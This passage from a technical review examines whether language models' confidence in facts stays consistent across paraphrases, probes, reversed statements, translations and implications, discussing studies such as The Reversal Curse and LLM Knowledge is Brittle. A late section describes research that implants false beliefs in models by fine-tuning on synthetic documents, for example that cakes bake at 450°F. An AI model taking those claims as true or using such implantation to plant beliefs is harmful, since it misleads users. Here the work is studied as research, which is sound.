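Scoring the same phrasings with a second estimator would help isolate the first estimator's error. Both estimators should respond to the model's confidence and to changes in meaning, but each has its own errors, so the covariance of their scores within a fact equals Var(k) + Var(m). If that covariance is 0.040, the remaining 0.0225 of the variance is the first estimator's error. People could then check the paraphrases and discard any that change the meaning. If the covariance falls to 0.025, the drop of 0.015 came from changes in meaning. In this example, the model's confidence accounts for 40% of the original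 variance, changes in meaning for 24% and the estimator's error for 36%.

This calculation fails if the estimators make the same errors. Two probes that use only the last token will both be affected by a paraphrase that ends in an unusual word, and the calculation would attribute that shared error to the model. Pairing a probe with a method that uses the model's output would be safer. Even with a perfect estimate of Var(k), we couldn't tell whether the model had encoded the fact poorly or misread the sentence.

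Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, decomposed the variance in whether a model's answers are right. They wrote R = 1 for a right answer and R = 0 for a wrong one, and collected several paraphrases of each problem. The law of total variance gives

Var(R) = average variance within a problem + variance of accuracy between problems

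The first term is the variance due to paraphrasing. It also determines their consistency measure, P_C, which is the chance that a model gets two paraphrases of a problem both right or both wrong:

P_C = 1 − 2 × variance due to paraphrasing

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so that Var(R) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it gets every paraphrase right for 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong for the rest, none of the variance comes from paraphrasing and P_C is 1. If it instead gets 80% of the paraphrases right for every problem, all of the variance comes from paraphrasing and P_C is 0.68.

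The problems test common sense, such as whether a bowling ball falling in the gutter makes it less likely that a woman is getting a strike. On one dataset, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large answered 84.6% of paraphrases correctly and had a P_C of 90.1%. These figures imply that about 38% of the variance in its correctness came from phrasing.

The law of total variance also holds for confidence scores, but Srikanth and colleagues chose correctness because low confidence can mean either that a model didn't understand a problem or that it couldn't solve it. Correctness can also be checked against a recorded answer without an estimator, so Var(e) disappears. The drawback, as with ParaRel, is that this measure misses a fall in confidence if the answer stays right.

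### Paraphrases that change the meaning

To keep Var(m) small, one of the researchers checked all 7,782 paraphrases, which crowdworkers had written for 1,000 problems. Three other people labelled a sample of 100, and the four agreed closely (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers had considered using an entailment classifier, as Mahaut and colleagues did, but found it too strict.

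They also had two language models write paraphrases and checked those in the same way. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent across the machine-written paraphrases than across the human ones, which differed more from the originals in vocabulary and syntax. Most studies of confidence consistency use machine-written paraphrases, so they may underestimate how much confidence depends on wording.

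Some of the extra variation with human paraphrases could still come from differences in meaning. The crowdworkers could add small details as long as the right answer stayed the same. For example, one acceptable paraphrase of "The man got a discount" was "The man saved 10% with a coupon". Such additions do little harm in a test of correctness, but they would matter in a test of confidence, because a model should assign a lower probability to the more specific claim.

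### Probes that fail on statements unlike their training data

Mahaut and colleagues got their P(True) scores from a type of probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell. This type of probe was the least robust of the ten estimators Xia and colleagues compared. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested it along with Burns and colleagues' method, which needs no labelled examples. The model was LLaMA 30B, according to the short version of their paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. They found that the methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". For example, the trained probe failed on negated versions of its own training statements.

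A probe that learns from "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" can succeed by detecting which places usually occur together. It would then give a high score to "Paris is not in France". The model might still represent the negated sentence correctly, in which case the error would be in the probe. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if language models have beliefs, these methods are unlikely to find them, for conceptual as well as practical reasons.

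A probe's classification of a sentence can also change while the sentence and the model stay the same. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) present P-StaT, which tests how stable a model's truth judgements are by changing which other statements count as true and leaving the tested statement unchanged. They tested 16 open models on statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs, and word definitions.

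The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from all other statements, including invented ones such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" and fictional ones such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They then moved the invented statements into the "true" group, retrained the probe, and counted the true statements it no longer classed as true. They did the same with the fictional statements. In another test, without probes, they put 100 invented or fictional statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was correct.

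| Share of true statements that lost their "true" verdict | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medical uses | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content destabilises a model's beliefs. In the prompt results, the model's answers do change. The percentages understate how often, because they include true statements that the model had rejected from the start. Among the true statements it had accepted, adding invented statements reversed its answer for 59% of the city statements, 66% of the medical ones and 53% of the definitions.

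The probe results need a different interpretation because retraining changed only the probe, while the model's activations for each tested sentence stayed the same. The 32.7% figure shows that invented definitions lie close to true ones in the model's activations, so a boundary drawn to include them excludes many true ones. For cities, the effect is barely larger than when the researchers labelled random vectors as true, which made the probe stop classifying 1.8% of the true statements as true.

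City locations were the most stable domain under the probe and the least stable under the prompt. So the choice of method can reverse a finding about which facts a model holds most firmly.

### Retraining probes on altered text

If a probe trained on ordinary sentences fails on altered ones, either the model no longer separates true from false in the altered text, or it separates them in a way the probe can't detect. To distinguish these two cases, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the altered text. If a new probe also fails, the failure can't be explained by poor transfer from ordinary to altered sentences.

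They tested ten models: four Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, four OLMo models and two Gemma 3 models. The statements came from four datasets. True-False has simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. For MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, they made statements by joining each question to one of its candidate answers. OpenBookQA needs some reasoning, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

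They altered the statements in five ways:

- Typos: one to five random character edits.
- Punctuation: a stray mark after every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- Negation, which makes true statements false and false ones true.
- "Yoda" word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- Translation into French and Spanish.

For each version, they used AUROC to measure how well three estimators separated true from false. The estimators were Azaria and Mitchell's three-layer probe, a linear probe, and the P(True) prompt with six worked examples. In all, they trained and tested over 2,000 probes.

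To put the alterations on a common scale, they used perplexity as a proxy for distance from the training data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. OLMo's training data is public, which made it possible to check perplexity as a proxy against the number of times six-token sequences from the statements occur in that data. Across the altered versions of True-False, average perplexity correlated at −0.69 with the logarithm of these counts.

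For Llama 3.1 8B, all three estimators had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, and AUROC fell as perplexity rose. For each model and dataset, the researchers fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity across the versions. The table gives the slopes, and a more negative slope means a faster decline.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU | True-False, P(True) prompt |
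|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
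| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.70 |

Of the 40 slopes for the three-layer probe (the first four columns of slopes), 38 are negative. Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn "shallow, non-robust knowledge representations" that depend on a statement's resemblance to the training data. They add that the decline also occurs on questions the model answers correctly. On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, the probe started from a higher AUROC but declined about as fast (a slope of −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions).

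Retraining the probes doesn't remove every measurement error. The researchers chose the best layer for each model using the original statements, then used the same layer for the altered ones. If a model separates true from false French statements at a different layer, the probe would miss it. Both probes also read only the last token, which changes when the word order changes.

The results also measure something other than confidence consistency. Like AUPRC in Mahaut and colleagues' study, AUROC can hold steady while the scores of individual facts change. A drop in AUROC shows that true and false statements have become harder to tell apart overall, but many facts may have shifted a little or a few may have shifted a lot.

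### What the slopes mean

Haller and colleagues call their slopes "standardized" but don't define the term. Standardizing usually means dividing each variable by its standard deviation. With a single predictor, the slope then equals the correlation, so it must lie between −1 and 1. Several of their slopes fall outside that range, including one of −5.30, so at least one variable must be on some other scale. The values would be plausible as percentage points of AUROC lost per unit of perplexity, but this is a guess.

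If the slopes are per unit of perplexity, using them to compare models is risky. Suppose AUROC falls by 15 points in each of two models. In the first, the alterations raise perplexity from 20 to 100, so the slope is −0.19. The second model predicts text better, and the alterations raise its perplexity from 10 to 40, so its slope is −0.50. The second would look far more brittle, even though AUROC fell by the same amount in both.

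The MMLU slope for Llama 3.1 8B is −1.76 in one part of the paper and −0.53 in another, probably because the two slopes cover different questions. The steeper slope comes from a subset of 11 topics, including three on high-school history that have very long questions and slopes of about −1.8 to −2.0. The shallower slope seems to cover all 57 topics. The slopes for individual topics average −1.06 in the subset and −0.79 overall, so the choice of topics explains at least the direction of the difference.

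A flat slope also does not always mean that a probe is robust. The researchers left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall. The starting AUROC for Gemma needs the same check, since its linear probe had slopes of exactly 0.00 on several datasets. Those slopes could mean that the probe was robust, that it never worked, or that perplexity covered a very wide range.

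### Model size

Llama 3.1 70B was the least robust model on all four datasets when measured with the three-layer probe. When measured with the P(True) prompt, it was more robust than the 8B model on True-False (−0.37 compared with −0.64) and MMLU, and differed little from it on the other two. A narrower range of perplexity can't explain why the two methods gave different results, since both used the same perplexity values for each model.

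The choice of layers might explain why the 70B model seemed to encode truth less robustly than the smaller models. For all but the smallest model, the researchers tried the probes on layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from the end, and the last. These cover the second half of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers well, but leave out most of the middle of the 70B model's 80. The 70B model's activations are also twice as wide, which makes it easier for a classifier to fit chance patterns in the same number of training statements. The 3B and 8B models had nearly equal slopes on True-False, so the evidence that larger models encode truth less robustly comes only from the 70B model and one family of probes.

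### Coverage in the training data

If models learn robustly from varied evidence, their knowledge of well-covered topics should be more robust. Haller and colleagues tested this on MMLU, using low perplexity as a sign of good coverage, and found no such advantage. High-school US history had a lower average perplexity than electrical engineering (6.3 versus 19.3) but a steeper slope (−1.80 versus −0.20). They infer that training on more numerous and varied occurrences of a fact does little to make a model's knowledge of it robust.

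Topic perplexity is a poor measure of variety because it reflects how familiar the prose is. A fact that the training data states once in ordinary textbook English and a fact that it states in fifty ways could both have low perplexity. So this result does not necessarily contradict the experiments with invented biographies, in which varying the wording and order made a large difference.

Part of the result may also come from measuring the slope per unit of perplexity. If typos and noise roughly double perplexity, they add about 6 units in US history and about 19 in electrical engineering. The same loss of AUROC would then give a slope about three times as steep in history. Electrical engineering also started with an AUROC of only 0.64, which left less room for it to fall.

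### Negation, translation and the missing paraphrases

Negation barely affected the retrained probes, so the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found was probably a failure of the old probe to transfer. This is the clearest case of apparent brittleness disappearing when the measurement changes.

The retraining result is weaker evidence that models represent the truth of negated statements. When every statement in a set is negated, a probe can still rely on which places usually occur together, provided it learns to label the familiar pairs false. It would score "Paris is not in France" low because Paris and France often occur together. Retraining shows that the activations contain enough information to sort the statements, but not that the model has a single truth signal that works for both affirmative and negated statements. The P(True) prompt, which can't relearn its labels, did noticeably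 worse on negated statements.

Translation, by contrast, hardly raised perplexity but reduced AUROC more than other alterations with a similar change in perplexity. Resemblance to the training data, at least as perplexity measures it, therefore can't fully explain the decline in AUROC.

The researchers used text that few people would write instead of ordinary paraphrases, because it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning but differ enough from the training data. A typo in "France" can split the name into unfamiliar tokens, and a model may then fail to recognise the country even if it still knows the fact. A random edit to a date or a name could even change whether the statement is true.

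The study shows that models are often worse at separating true statements from false ones when the text is damaged or unusual, but it doesn't show how much of the variation that Mahaut and colleagues measured between clean English paraphrases comes from the model.

### Sentences the model has and hasn't seen

If inconsistency comes from memorised wording, a model should treat a sentence from its training data differently from a paraphrase of that sentence, and the difference should be smaller for sentences it has never seen. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) tested this with conclusions from medical abstracts, half from the Pile, a public training set, and half from abstracts published after 2024. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each conclusion. Six of their seven models had trained on the Pile, and the seventh, a Qwen model,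 served as a control.

The models classified each sentence as describing a direct causal relation, a conditional one, a correlation or no relation. Their answers were no more consistent across paraphrases for sentences from the Pile than for new ones. No model's accuracy differed by more than 1.3 percentage points between original sentences and their paraphrases. When asked to choose between an original sentence and its paraphrases, the models trained on the Pile picked the original 24.8% of the time, which is about chance.

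These results don't support the idea that inconsistency comes from memorised sentences, but they are weak evidence against it. The task gives the model a sentence and asks it to classify the relation, so it doesn't require recall. Accuracy ranged from 17.5% to 32.8%, where guessing would give 25%, and a model that guesses won't benefit from having seen the sentence. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also point out that a model hasn't necessarily memorised a sentence that appears in the Pile, since earlier work suggests that reliable memorisation takes a hundred or more repetitions.

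Their measures of consistency also give conflicting results. Judged by the correlation between the probabilities a model gives to the options under two phrasings, Qwen was fairly consistent (above 0.71) and the others were not (below 0.2). Judged by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, the Pythia models were among the most consistent (below 0.15) and Qwen was much less consistent (above 0.5).

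The models' confidence explains both results. Pythia gave the four options nearly equal probabilities, so its distributions were always similar, but the small differences that determine a correlation were mostly noise. Qwen usually put more than 95% of the probability on one option, so its distributions were nearly the same when it kept its answer and very far apart when it changed its answer. Which model appears consistent therefore depends on which of these measures a study reports.

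### Facts a model encodes but doesn't state

The variation may also arise between what a model encodes and what it writes. Estimators that use the output would then vary with wording even if the encoding were stable. Orgad and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence of such a gap by using a probe to choose the best of 30 sampled answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues then defined and measured the gap in *Inside-Out* (2025).

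They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks answers to a question about it:

K = share of (correct answer, wrong answer) pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

An external score uses only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, while an internal score uses its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if K is higher with an internal score than with any external one. This test is stricter than classifying separate statements as true or false, because a model could often recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

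They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe trained mostly on questions the model could answer. The external scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the result of the P(True) prompt.

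The probe gave the highest K for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. The P(True) prompt always gave the best external score, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows Gemma's scores for the six answers.

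| Answer | Probability of the answer | P(True) prompt | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so by this definition Gemma knows the fact perfectly. But the probe's highest score is 0.465, so a filter that accepted only scores above 0.5 would reject every answer. If a paraphrase raised that score to 0.55, the filter would accept that answer, even though the ranking might not change.

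In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Gekhman and colleagues see this as a limit on how models generate text. The probe may instead have supplied some of the knowledge by learning what correct answers tend to look like. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping facts from the test questions out of the probe's training data. They also used the model's most probable answers as the probe's correct examples, so a probe that had learned to favour probable answers would have given a low rank to answers the model never produced.

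Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

The definition of K averages over all paraphrases of a question, but the experiment used one phrasing per question to limit the computation. Calculating K separately for each phrasing would help show why confidence varies. Suppose rewording a question lowers K from 1.0 to 0.6 when the score is the probability of the answer, but leaves it at 1.0 when the score comes from the probe. The model would then still encode the fact after the rewording, which would affect only whether the model can state it. If K fell with both scores, the more likely explanation would be that the model had misread the question or had tied the fact to its original wording.

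## Whether learning carries over to reversed statements, other languages and implications

Rewording changes a sentence only slightly, so a model might recall a fact in every paraphrase but fail to recall it when the sentence is translated or reversed. Whether that counts as abstraction depends on how broadly "equivalent phrasings" is defined.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The table lists ways to test that fact, ordered roughly by how much they differ from the training sentence.

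| Change | Example | Relation to the training sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Daphne Barrington is the person who directed 'A Journey Through Time'" | Equivalent |
| Question | "What is Daphne Barrington the director of?" | A correct answer states the same fact |
| Translation | "Daphne Barrington est la réalisatrice de 'A Journey Through Time'" | Equivalent |
| Reversal | "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" | Equivalent |
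| Implication | "Daphne Barrington has directed something" | Follows from it, but not the other way round |

A model should be equally confident in equivalent statements. Some reversals are only nearly equivalent. For example, "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" specifies his sex, while "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" does not. A model should be at least as confident in an implication as in the fact it follows from, and may reasonably be more confident.

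Many implications also depend on a second fact. If a model gives 0.95 to "The Louvre is in Paris" and 0.90 to "Paris is in France", it must give at least 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85 to "The Louvre is in France" to be consistent. A score of 0.87 would be high enough, but 0.40 would be too low.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions for 90 celebrities. The name always came first for 30 of them, the description always came first for another 30, and the last 30 appeared in both orders to help the models learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, making 3,600 training sentences. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these and tested it with wordings that were not in the training set. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer.

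| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to scoring, because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. The 96.7% shows that the model could recall facts from newly worded prompts, so it would have done well on a paraphrase test that kept the original order. But it almost never recalled the same facts when the order was reversed.

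When Berglund and colleagues tested the models in reverse, giving a description from the name-first group, the correct name was not significantly more probable than a random one. They ran this test three times at each of four model sizes. Other training settings and a larger dataset of 40,000 sentences didn't help.

"The Reversal Curse" also reports a test of GPT-4 on real celebrities. When asked for a celebrity's parent, GPT-4 named one 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent in each pair and asked for the child, it named the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and the pairs include only parents GPT-4 had already named. GPT-4's training may also have discouraged it from discussing private individuals, though Llama 1 models without such training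 showed a similar gap.

All these tests require recall, whereas P(True) requires a model only to judge a complete statement. The statement "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" contains both the title and the name. A model that learned in training to recall the title from her name could do so when it reaches her name, then check the result against the title it has just read. It might therefore give both orders the same P(True) even if it could never produce her name from the title. Sequence probability would probably differ between the two orders, because it includes the probability of the name given the description. So whether learning appears to carry over to the reversed statement may depend on the estimator.

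### Why models fail to reverse facts

The most direct explanation is the training objective. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" reinforces the prediction of B from a context that contains A. The model gets no direct training from that sentence in the separate task of predicting A from B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B.

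Models trained with objectives other than next-word prediction do better on reversed statements. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing spans of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A fine-tuning method designed to reduce the problem raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

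Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that models fail on reversed statements because of how they represent the things facts are about. They trained standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on facts that used a single symbol for each person or relation. Most facts appeared in both directions, and they tested the models on facts that had appeared in only one. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

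So next-token prediction doesn't rule out learning to reverse facts. Wang and Sun suggest that when names are made of several tokens, a model may represent a person one way when reading their name and another way when about to produce it, and similar names may interfere with each other during training.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a partial remedy that uses no reversed facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented couples, with three kinds of statement for each:

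- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

None of these statements specifies who Bob's wife is, but the model answered that question correctly about 50% of the time. It almost never did so when it trained only on statements such as "The husband of Alice is Bob". The model never learned to reverse the facts when "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the added statement about the wife of Alice's husband.

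Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% when each name had three tokens. This fits Wang and Sun's account, since a single-token name is easier to represent consistently. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name after "wife of", which produces "The wife of Bob is Bob".

### Learning from the prompt and from fine-tuning

A model that can't reverse a fact from its training data can often reverse the same fact when it appears in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with placing the same dataset in its prompt. In both cases, they asked the model to choose between possible answers.

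The model reversed facts about invented celebrities almost perfectly when they were in its prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on those facts, its accuracy was near zero, worse than guessing, because it always chose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description.

Lampinen and colleagues also built a hierarchy of 110 categories with the structure of real-world knowledge and nonsense names. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes", so "gruds are a type of abmes". They described it in 2,200 short documents and used four kinds of test:

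- Rewordings of trained facts.
- Reversals, such as "abmes include gruds".
- Syllogisms: if gruds are abmes and abmes are "rony" (warm-blooded), gruds are rony.
- New categories, for which the documents gave only the parent category and the model had to infer the rest.

Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals here, unlike with the celebrities. The researchers suggest that a model can also get the answer from related facts. For example, a model that has read that eagles have wings may associate eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles". Putting the documents in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, especially for reversals and syllogisms, but it barely helped with new categories.

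The fine-tuned model's failures therefore come from what fine-tuning stores or how the model retrieves it, not from a general inability to reverse statements. Lampinen and colleagues used models' ability to reverse statements by having a model write rewordings, reversals and inferences from the training documents, then fine-tuning on those too. This often worked better than putting the documents in the prompt. But the added text contains the reversed statements, so success on them may mean only that the model has learned each statement and its reversal separately.

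### One fact or two entries

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internal workings of models that had overcome the reversal curse. They trained BERT-large to fill in hidden words and fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on passages, each preceded by a copy with some words hidden. On the invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%, compared with close to 0% for standard fine-tuning.

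Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the first name in a fact during training, so the model never had to predict it from the rest. This supports the explanation based on the training objective, because the models recalled the first name only when they had been trained to predict it.

They then compared the models' activations just before the answer in each direction. If a model stored one fact and used it both ways, one might expect its activations for "A is B" and the reverse to be closer than those for unrelated facts, but the two were far apart. They also used a probe to look for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse. In Gemma, the probe couldn't distinguish this step from the difference between two unrelated facts, and in BERT, it mostly confused the step with the difference between two facts about the same entity.

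Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored each direction as a separate entry. Their evidence is suggestive but not strong. The model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so its activations just before answering would probably differ even if both answers drew on the same stored fact. They also acknowledge that the probe could detect only linear relationships.

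### Facts learned in another language

Translation keeps the meaning and usually the order of a statement, but can change almost every token. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured how much learning a fact in one language helps a model recall it in another. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in two languages and inserted documents containing 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". The documents stated each fact in varied ways, and the researchers tested it with separate multiple-choice questions in each language.

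The researchers split the facts into 16 groups. Each group appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in language A and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in language B, covering every combination. They then fitted a line to the results:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

transfer from B to A = 100 × β_B / β_A

Suppose each Arabic exposure raises accuracy on Arabic questions by 0.04 percentage points and each English exposure raises it by 0.004. Transfer from English to Arabic is then 10%, meaning that ten English documents raise accuracy as much as one Arabic document. The table gives the average transfer across both directions. The last column shows the results when the researchers replaced each Arabic or Russian word with an English equivalent but kept the original word order and grammar.

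| Languages and model size | Ordinary text | Words replaced with English ones |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic, 360 million parameters | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian, 360 million parameters | 1.9% | 23.3% |

To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except for their token numbers, none of which appeared in both copies. Transfer was effectively zero (−2.6%), and it was no better in a 7-billion-parameter model. They conclude that separate sets of tokens are enough to stop knowledge learned in one copy from carrying over to the other.

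The model learned such similar structures for the two copies that a linear transformation could largely map one onto the other, so it seems fair to expect it to connect them, even though it had little direct evidence that they meant the same thing. Even mixing Arabic and English words in the same text, which does provide direct links, raised transfer to only 2.2%.

When the researchers forced matching tokens in the two English copies to share half of their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), transfer rose to 82.7%. Sharing tokens helped only if they had the same meaning in both languages. Writing Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3% transfer, and replacing Arabic words with randomly chosen English ones gave 3.0%.

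The exact percentages depend on fitting a straight line, but accuracy rises quickly with the first exposures and then more slowly. The groups with 1,000 exposures influence the line most, so the score could miss a benefit from the first few documents in another language. The models also trained on far less text than current commercial systems, and the larger model transferred more between English and Arabic.

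These results cast doubt on whether agreement across translations is evidence of a single stored fact. Mahaut and colleagues found strong correlations between some models' English and French scores, which might reflect either a shared encoding or separate learning in each language. Text in both languages mentions that the Louvre is in Paris, so a model could have learned the fact twice. Names such as "Louvre" also have the same spelling, and probably share many tokens, in both languages. The invented facts rule out separate learning because the researchers know which languages stated them.

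### Implanted facts and what follows from them

Implications differ most from the training sentence, yet models can be surprisingly good at them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models treat 24 false claims as true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F). For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assumed it was true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

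They defined depth of belief by three properties:

- Generality: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks.
- Robustness: whether it keeps to the claim under challenge.
- Internal representation: whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. None of these prompts stated the false claim. The fine-tuned models usually gave answers consistent with the claim, even when it was several steps removed from the question. Their answers also mostly stayed consistent with it when they debated another model and when they were told that they had been fine-tuned on something false.

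Putting the false claim in the prompt also affected answers to indirect questions, but the model often abandoned it under challenge. A method that directly edits the weights associated with a fact did poorly on almost every test. (These are the reverse of Lampinen and colleagues' results, where the prompt did better, but the false claims had to compete with what the model already knew.)

Fine-tuning worked least well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Probes could still distinguish most of the implanted false claims from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues note that the probes may have detected traces of the artificial documents instead of disbelief.

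They also varied the diversity of the documents while keeping their number at 40,000. In the least diverse set, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Greater diversity barely changed performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones. As in the biography experiments, rewording alone didn't provide enough variety. So two models could do equally well on direct questions about a fact even if only one of them could use it elsewhere.

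However, some of the apparent reasoning may be recall. Each set of documents was based on a description that included supporting details and possible implications, so the model may have read about the effects of a hotter oven as well as the temperature itself. More diverse documents would probably cover more of these effects.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reduced this problem by testing claims that were not in the training documents. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, with each document preceded by the claim it was about, then put a new claim in the prompt. On simple questions, the original model acted on the new claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

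On estimates and questions about consequences, the model often came close to one fine-tuned on documents about that claim, though it abandoned the claim more easily when challenged. A model can therefore work out many of a claim's implications without being trained on them, at least when the claim is in its prompt. The experiment doesn't show that it can do so from a single sentence in its training data.

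### Degrees of abstraction, or no fact at all

One could say that abstraction comes in degrees, so a model that recalls a fact in new wordings but not in reverse has abstracted it from its wording but not from its direction. A stricter view is that a fact has no direction. On that view, a model that can name Daphne Barrington's film when given her name, but can't name her when given the film, doesn't know the fact and has only learned how to continue a sentence about her.

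The two views lead to different predictions.

| Experiment | Graded view | Strict view |
|---|---|---|
| Train on "A is B" in more varied ways | Recall of A from B gradually improves | It stays at chance until training makes the model predict A from B |
| Teach both directions, then change one | The other direction changes too, at least partly | The other direction stays the same |
| Compare confidence in both directions across many facts | The scores are related, even for facts stated in one order | They are unrelated unless the training data contains both orders |

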